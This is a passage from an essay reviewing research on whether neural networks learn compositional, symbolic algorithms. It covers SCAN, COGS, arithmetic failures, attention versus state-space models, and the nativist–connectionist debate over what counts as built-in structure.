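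In that language, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. "Wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue, green, red, green.

Twenty-five people learned the same language from the same 14 examples and answered 80.7% of the new instructions correctly. Lake and Baroni's transformer averaged 92.9% over ten training runs and got a perfect score in the best one. A transformer of the same design, trained in the usual way on just the 14 examples, got every new instruction wrong.

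The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one colour. This similarity is less impressive because a fifth of the training answers were deliberate mistakes of these kinds, a share the researchers chose to match human accuracy. A symbolic model with the correct rules and the same biases predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

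For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the words in most episodes, so that "walk" might mean JUMP. The error rate on the "jump" test fell to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for a similar transformer not trained this way. However, the shuffling also put JUMP into all kinds of action sequences during training, and the original test was hard because JUMP had been absent from them. On the length test, the error rate was 100%.

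Lake and Baroni stress that they added no symbolic machinery, so the network must have learned to be systematic from the data. A nativist can reply that people wrote the program that generated the languages, and that every one of those languages demonstrates that a function applies to any word. The network did learn more than a list of languages, since it was over 99% accurate in applying 26 rules that no training episode had used. But these rules had the same general form as the ones it had practised, and Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes. They add that children do not learn from thousands of invented grammars.

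The experiment is good evidence that gradient descent can build a mechanism for attaching new meanings to words and then combining them. It is much weaker evidence that training on ordinary experience would produce that mechanism. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that language models get similar practice from text, since predicting the next word often depends on patterns introduced earlier in the same passage. The benefit was still limited in 2023, when GPT-4 answered 58% of the instructions correctly if the examples and questions ran from short to long, but only 14% if they came in random order.

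### From sentences to meanings

SCAN's commands are much simpler than English. *COGS* (2020), by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, tests whether a network can translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A balloon was drawn by Emma" becomes a formula stating that there is a balloon and that Emma drew it. In training, some words and phrases appear only in certain positions. For example, "the cake on the plate" may appear only as the object of a verb, and the test then uses it as the subject.

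Kim and Linzen's networks translated 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences correctly, but only 16% to 35% of those with new combinations. A year later, Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's score on the new combinations from 35% to 81% by changing basic settings, such as how long they trained it and how they scaled the word vectors. The first result therefore reflected those settings more than the limits of what gradient descent can learn.

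The COGS benchmark has 21 kinds of new combination. Eighteen put familiar words in new places, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares to filling in a fixed template. In Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiments, an ordinary transformer made mistakes on only 6% of these, and meta-learning reduced the error rate to 0.87%. The other three kinds require new sentence structures, and even the meta-trained network always failed on them. Parsers designed to build meanings from parts handled them almost perfectly, which shows a clear advantage for built-in structure.

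However, the notation causes some of the difficulty. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the formulas strongly affect the scores. For instance, the formulas number each variable by the position of its word, so a longer sentence can require numbers that never appeared in training. A network might interpret such a sentence correctly but still write the wrong formula.

High scores can also mislead because, as Kim, Linzen and Paul Smolensky warned in 2022, a language model has probably seen the supposedly new combinations of words in its earlier training text. When they replaced the key words with invented ones, the language model T5 did worse on COGS. It did worst when the invented words had untrained vectors, which fits the later finding that transformers handle unseen tokens badly.

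### Matching fragments of past calculations

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked whether much larger models combine steps or recall pieces of earlier solutions. They tested the models on multiplication, logic puzzles and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without taking two neighbours. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right.

They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written-out solution steps. They also continued the question-and-answer training for 420,000 training steps, at a cost of about $50,000, to see whether a general method would emerge late, but the model still failed on larger problems.

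To find out what the model had learned, Dziri and colleagues described each calculation as a graph linking intermediate results to the earlier ones they depend on. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carry of 6, and 7 × 4 + 6 = 34. They counted how often the complete calculation behind each intermediate result had appeared in training. These calculations had appeared much more often for problems the model got right. When the model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, its written steps contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time, so those steps could not fully explain the answers.

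Some parts of an answer don't require the whole calculation. Dziri and colleagues measured this with

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y given X)) / H(Y)

where H is uncertainty, Y is a digit of the answer and X is part of the question. The value is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X is no help. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, which gives a value of 1. The first digits also reveal a lot. Any number in the forties times any number in the thirties lies between 1,200 and 1,911, so the product must begin with 1. The models learned such patterns, which can make a partly correct answer look like real multiplication.

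*Faith and Fate* found only a correlation between familiar fragments and correct answers, and the researchers could not examine GPT-3's internal activity. Their broader conclusion, that transformers may have a basic weakness in combining steps, has not held up well. In informal tests in 2024, Yuntian Deng found that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, could multiply numbers of up to about nine digits fairly accurately, so the three-digit failure is gone. The paper is still good evidence that one large transformer, trained thoroughly on answers or steps, learned something narrower than the school method.

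### Scale and coverage

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found success with the simplest kind of network, the layered design that Marcus criticised. They generated families of tasks from a set of modules, where each module is a table of weights, Θ. A task combines a few of them:

output = Ω × ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

Here x is the input, each z sets the strength of one module (0 if the task does not use it), and Ω is a table that all tasks share. The network received x and a description of the task and had to produce the output, including for combinations of modules it had never seen.

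Larger networks and more training tasks both improved results on new combinations. With 16 modules and tasks that combined up to three of them, the networks' outputs accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held whether the task description was a list of strengths, a sentence or a few worked examples. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

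Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a layered network can approximate such a family with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every combination would take far more units, which may explain why training finds the general solution. The proof shows what a network can represent, but it is not yet known when gradient descent is guaranteed to reach that solution.

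Success depended on which combinations the training data covered. The networks failed if a module never appeared, and did worse if some modules were rare. They also failed if the modules fell into groups that never mixed. If A appears only with B, and C only with D, several families of tasks can fit the training data but give different answers for A with C, so no learner can be sure which answer is right. The "jump" test in SCAN is an extreme case, since "jump" never appears with any other word in training. People succeed there because they assume that a new verb works like the old ones. A network needs to get that assumption from its design or from other data.

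Training does not have to cover every combination. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), robots trained on a quarter of 64 tasks, chosen to cover the relevant pairs of components, had a 78.2% success rate on the tasks they had not practised, compared with 78.6% across all tasks for robots trained on all 64. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) that the variety of training data mattered more than the quantity for image models. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study in which larger language models, fine-tuned to translate sentences into formal representations, usually did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse.

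These results weaken the nativist claim that an ordinary network needs special parts to combine what it has learned. They also limit the connectionist reply, because the researchers could check coverage only because they knew the modules in advance. Nobody has a list of the modules for language or for most real problems.

### Learning addition from the wrong end

Even when training succeeds, a network may not learn the parts of a procedure in the order a teacher would choose. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. The transformers learned the digits of the answer in order from the thousands to the units, even when they had to write the units first, as a pupil would.

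The reason is that a single input digit helps to predict some digits of the answer but not others. If one of the four numbers begins with 9, the total is likely to be large, which helps to predict the thousands digit. But knowing one number's units digit doesn't help to predict the units digit of the answer, because the other three units digits can shift it to any value with equal probability. As with parity, the network's predictions don't improve until it uses all the relevant digits together.

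Learning the higher digits makes the lower ones easier because it gives the network information about carries. In a simpler sum of two numbers, if the units column contains a 1 and produces a carry, the other digit must be 9 and the digit written must be 0. The 1 alone would not determine the digit written. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The network then failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. It also failed when they left the answers correct but stopped training on the thousands digit.

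An unusual order of learning does no harm if the network ends up with a correct method. Zhao and colleagues found clearer harm in sorting, where the network learned to compare all the digit positions at once. Given 6589 and 6682, it might write 6582 and 6689, swapping the last digits. Such mixtures appeared in 6.63% of cases when two of the digit comparisons disagreed, as they do here, and in 3.61% when they agreed. A program that moves each number between registers as a unit could not make this mistake.

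The order of learning in addition changed little in networks ten times larger and in a language model with a billion parameters. Two formats for writing out the steps changed the order but did not produce the school sequence. Zhao and colleagues also tested ten open-source language models on word problems that asked for a total, such as the number of DVDs a shop had sold. Every model became less accurate as the researchers added up to six more groups of customers, often because it left out an amount or counted one twice. The mistakes resemble the mixtures in sorting, but the experiment does not show that they have the same cause.

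## What counts as built in

Researchers usually helped the networks that did best in the earlier tests by giving them a memory tape, making them share weights or choosing examples that covered the right combinations. Nativists count such help as built-in structure, while connectionists tend to see it as ordinary engineering that leaves the algorithm to training. Every network's design includes some structure, so the dispute is about how much of an algorithm the design already contains.

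A designer usually settles eight things before training begins:

| Supplied in advance | What it gives towards a symbolic algorithm | What training still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Connections and layers | Which values the network can combine, and how many steps it can take before answering | What each unit computes |
| Weights shared across positions | A step learned in one column works in every column | The step itself |
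| Attention | A memory that the network can search | What to store, and under which key |
| Tokens | Ready-made symbols, identical wherever they occur | What the symbols stand for |
| Position codes | Addresses, or material for making them | How to get from one address to the next |
| Starting weights | Nothing specific if they are random, but a whole computer in Abbe and Sandon's proof | Nearly everything, or very little |
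| Objective | A ranking of possible solutions | A route to one that ranks highly |
| Order of examples | Credit for getting part of the algorithm right | How to join the parts |

Some of these are easy to overlook. A network that receives 6,047 as four tokens, one per digit, already has the units of school arithmetic, whereas one given a photograph of the number would first have to discover digits. Each of the eight can make a carry register or a table of digit sums easier or harder to learn, though none of them is itself such a part.

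### Attention as a designed memory

Attention comes closest to being a piece of symbolic machinery. Griffiths and colleagues point out that it lets information at one position direct the network to another, which is the kind of memory addressing that symbolic computing depends on. If q is a position's query, and k and v are the key and value (the content) at each position it searches, the weighted average described earlier is

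w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

where each weight w is proportional to e^(q · k) and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a transformer is given "x = 7, y = 4" and must retrieve the value of y. If its query scores 5 against the key for y and 0 against the key for x, the attention weights on y and x are about 0.993 and 0.007. If the values are plain numbers, the output is 0.993 × 4 + 0.007 × 7, or about 4.02.

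The designer decides that every position gets an entry, that later positions can search the entries, and that a close match counts for far more than a poor one. Training adjusts the three tables of weights that turn a position's vector into its query, key and value. With random tables, the lookup runs the same way but returns a meaningless mixture. The network that Wu and colleagues trained on short programs learned its operation for binding variables, but that operation uses a memory built into the design.

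Attention supplies an addressable memory but not a register like a computer's, because a language model that works from left to right adds entries and never changes earlier ones. If x is 7 and later becomes 4, the model has to learn to prefer the newer entry.

### Copying without attention

To measure what this memory contributes, researchers compare transformers with state-space models, which do without it. A state-space model reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, called its state:

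new state = u(old state, next token)

where u is a function that training adjusts. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, compared the two designs on copying strings of random letters. They proved that if a model has S possible states, and the strings have L letters from an alphabet of D, the share it gets wrong is greater than

1 − S / D^L

A model with a 1,000-bit state has 2^1,000 possible states. A random letter from a 26-letter alphabet carries 4.7 bits, so the model cannot reliably copy more than about 212 random letters.

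Real models have much more room than that. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If a model with a state of that size fails on a much shorter string, it fails because training did not find a way to store the string.

The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, with about 160 million parameters each, and a smaller LSTM. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM never learned the task. In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while that of the transformers declined gradually. One transformer copied strings of 1,000 tokens almost perfectly, using a position code from the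 researchers' proof. This code restricts some attention heads to the last few tokens and lets others attend to everything.

Jelassi and colleagues put repeated sequences in the test strings to find out how this transformer kept its place when letters recur, as they do in "banana". Repeats of up to four letters had little effect on accuracy, but it fell when five or more letters repeated. The network was apparently using the last five letters it had written to look up the next one. Training had found this lookup key for a memory that people had built in.

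State-space models do well on some tasks. In one, the model had to find a given sequence in a text and write what followed it. When the sequence came before the text, state-space models succeeded on longer inputs too, because they could ignore everything that did not match. Jelassi and colleagues also cite work in which LSTMs easily kept track of one changing value while transformers failed on unfamiliar inputs. The architecture thus builds in a form of storage, which is something like a register in recurrent models and something like an addressable memory in models with attention.

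The difference also appears in models trained on ordinary text. With phone books of 70 or more names, a transformer with 410 million parameters looked up numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba generally predicts text slightly better than a transformer of the same size.

Newer state-space models have not closed the gap on their own. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), Mamba2 models trained on five million strings of 50 to 100 tokens barely managed strings of 150 and scored zero at 200. Adding some attention helps a great deal. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a pair of tokens and repeat the next three. Models that mixed state-space and attention blocks needed about a tenth as much data as pure state-space models. After training on inputs of at most 100 tokens, the mixed models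 with the most attention stayed nearly perfect on inputs up to about ten times as long. Position codes also mattered. A transformer without them needed as much data as the state-space models, and one with the usual code did worse than Mamba2 on longer inputs.

### Convolution, AlphaZero and general-purpose parts

Marcus counts parts like these as innate structure. His standard example is convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns to recognise a cat in one corner can recognise it in another. LeCun became known for convolutional networks, and Marcus, in arguing against him, cites them as a built-in constraint that made learning more efficient.

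Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same argument to DeepMind's game programs. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves, and DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that its programmers had supplied the board, the rules, convolutional layers suited to Go, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on the results. They also added a procedure that made use of the Go board's symmetry, since rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. The programmers left this procedure out for chess, where it would not work, so that choice also drew on human knowledge of the two games.

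An earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had neither tree search nor built-in rules. Marcus suspected that it would fail at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo succeeded partly because it had both. The inference is plausible, but he had no published comparison to support it. He acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many tasks.

Browning and LeCun define built-in symbol manipulation more narrowly, as a module that gradient descent cannot train, with symbols and means of manipulating them that people designed. Convolution and attention do not fit this definition because both work on continuous vectors and serve many kinds of task. Griffiths and colleagues add that new architectures alone do not make a network systematic, even when its training data are perfectly systematic. Attention alone therefore cannot explain a transformer's success.

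But the definition leaves out too much. Gradient descent can train a Neural Turing Machine end to end, yet people designed every operation on its memory. Marcus also denies that symbols and differentiable systems exclude each other. A better guide is how much of the particular algorithm a part already contains. Convolution contains none of the steps of addition. Tree search is a complete symbolic procedure, so AlphaZero does support Marcus's position. Attention falls between the two because it provides a memory but no program for using it.

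### Letting only relations through

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews networks designed for this middle ground, whose later stages receive only the relations between objects. If the objects are a dog, a cat and a dog, the later stages receive "first and second differ, first and third match, second and third differ". A plane, a car and a plane produce the same message, so a rule learned from the animals applies to the vehicles without further training.

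The Emergent Symbol Binding Network has two separate pathways and a memory. One pathway turns each picture into a key. A controller in the other pathway stores a value of its own beside that key. When a new picture arrives, the network compares it with the stored keys and gives the controller the values stored with the best matches. The controller never receives the picture. Backpropagation trains the whole system, and nobody specifies what the controller's values should represent.

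In tests with 100 objects, most designs learned rules such as ABA when all the objects appeared in training. When the researchers held back 95 of the objects for testing, only the Emergent Symbol Binding Network still did well. It can learn such rules from as few as four examples. Networks that had a memory but did not separate the pathways, such as the Neural Turing Machine, needed about ten times as much training data and generalised less well.

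Webb and colleagues describe the controller's values as learned symbols. A nativist can reply that an operation over variables must treat a variable separately from its contents, and that here the wiring enforced this separation from the start. The reply is fair, because the designer had to know that the task depended only on relations. Training can still add structure that the designer did not specify. In *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024), the same restriction led a network to represent the relevant features of objects separately.

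### A symbolic prior in the starting weights

A designer can also keep an ordinary network and change only its starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, began with a program that generates formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. The program combines simple operations such as "one or more copies of" and produces languages with short definitions more often than complicated ones.

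The researchers then trained an LSTM on these languages in 25,000 episodes. In each episode, they trained a copy of the network on some of a new language's strings and tested it on others. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. They then tested the network on 56 languages that were not in its training. It needed slightly more examples than a symbolic learner that searches for rules directly, while the same LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many as the symbolic learner. The network with adjusted weights took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the symbolic learner took up to seven days.

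Tarshish and colleagues (2026) found in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that the network had learned less than these scores suggest. The scores depended on the 25 most frequent strings in each language, many of which usually appear in training. On the counting language a^n b^n, the network had a perfect score after training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, but it correctly predicted where strings end only for strings with up to 38 a's. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. The symbolic learner had found the exact rule, which works for any number of a's.

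The network also depended on short training. When McCoy and Griffiths gave it 10 or 100 strings from a new language, they trained it for only 6 to 15 passes through them. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, its predictions for unseen strings got worse, most clearly in languages with many possible strings. They point out that practice had changed the starting weights but not the objective, and two of them had already shown that the usual objective does not favour a correct counter.

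Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that such practice puts working mechanisms, such as counters, into the weights instead of a general preference for simple rules. Practice on a single language could help as much as practice on 5,000, provided that a useful mechanism improved performance on that language. Whoever picks the language is in effect choosing a part for the model, although gradient descent still has to build it.

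The same ambiguity affects every pretrained language model that learns a new task. Its starting weights come from earlier training on text, and Griffiths and colleagues stress that these weights can give it very different inductive biases from those of a network trained from scratch. A connectionist can call these biases learned, but the model has them before it starts learning the new task.

### Models that write and run code

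Many AI systems now use symbolic tools outside the network. For example, a language model writes a program, an ordinary interpreter runs it, and the model reads the result. In July 2025, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that OpenAI and xAI had unintentionally vindicated combining neural networks with symbols. He wrote that networks learn well but generalise poorly, and that the reverse is true of symbolic systems.

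Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) made the same case about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Marcus counts it as a hybrid because its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file of conventional if-then logic, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He also counts models that call a code interpreter as hybrids, because they are "asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work".

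He is right that these systems contain symbolic machinery that training did not produce. He also claims that Claude Code is better because of this machinery, not scaling, but the essay offers no test of that. Testing it would require running the same software with a weaker model, and the same model with simpler software.

Connectionists reply that a trained network wrote the program. An interpreter runs correct and incorrect programs alike, so the network has to choose the variables and put the steps in order. As for the surrounding software, Browning and LeCun had already dismissed as "semantics" the similar question of whether the code needed to implement a deep learning system makes it a hybrid.

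This reply credits training with the program but not with the registers, the memory or the adding circuit, which came with the computer. If a model answers an addition problem by writing "a + b" and running it, the processor does the adding, so the answer isn't evidence about whether the network could add. If the model writes out the column method, it has the algorithm in some form, though it may well have learned the method from programs that people wrote.

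Outside tools can also make up for a part the network lacks. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that using tools lets state-space models solve longer problems than those they were trained on.

### Removing one part at a time

A practical way to separate what training builds from what was supplied is to remove one supplied part, retrain the network on the same task and see whether training rebuilds what is missing. Marcus describes DeepMind's work on Go as a series of such reductions. He objects that a smaller set of innate parts is not better in itself, and that a set that is enough for board games may not be enough for anything else. Both are good reasons not to generalise from one task, but the test can still show what training can build for that task.

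Several experiments already come close to it:

| Part left out | Task | What training achieved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Copying strings | Learned the training lengths from about 100 times as many examples, but failed on longer strings |
| Position codes | Finding a sequence in a text | Learned the task from more data, and did better on longer inputs than with the usual code |
| Relational bottleneck | Rules such as ABA | Succeeded with familiar objects, but not when 95 of 100 were new |
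| Weights shared across positions | Copying binary numbers | Copied 12% of odd numbers after training on even ones |
| Written-out steps | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Got fewer than 1% of the products right |

In three of the five cases, training found a substitute that worked on familiar inputs but did not generalize as far as the designed part. Position codes are the exception, partly because a transformer designed to read from left to right has more earlier tokens to attend to at each new position, so it can work out the order without a code. When training seems to rebuild a part from nothing, it may therefore be relying on something else the designer supplied.

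The network also has to train again after the removal. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three trained language models that combined it with recurrent layers. All three completely lost the ability to find a fact in a long text, and repeating the text and the question did not restore it. The experiment shows that these models relied on attention, but the other layers had no opportunity to learn to find facts without it.

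Models built without attention learn some of what attention does. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that state-space models develop a small set of internal channels that are "functionally analogous" to the attention heads that transformers use to repeat earlier patterns. Disabling these channels weakened the copying more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen channels.

Removing only some of a built-in part is less informative than removing all of it. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a version of the language model Llama-3.2-1B that kept the 20 attention heads most important for retrieval and replaced the other 492 with state-space heads. In the new model, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 replacements. The remaining attention heads provided enough built-in memory that training put little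 pressure on the replacements to learn retrieval.
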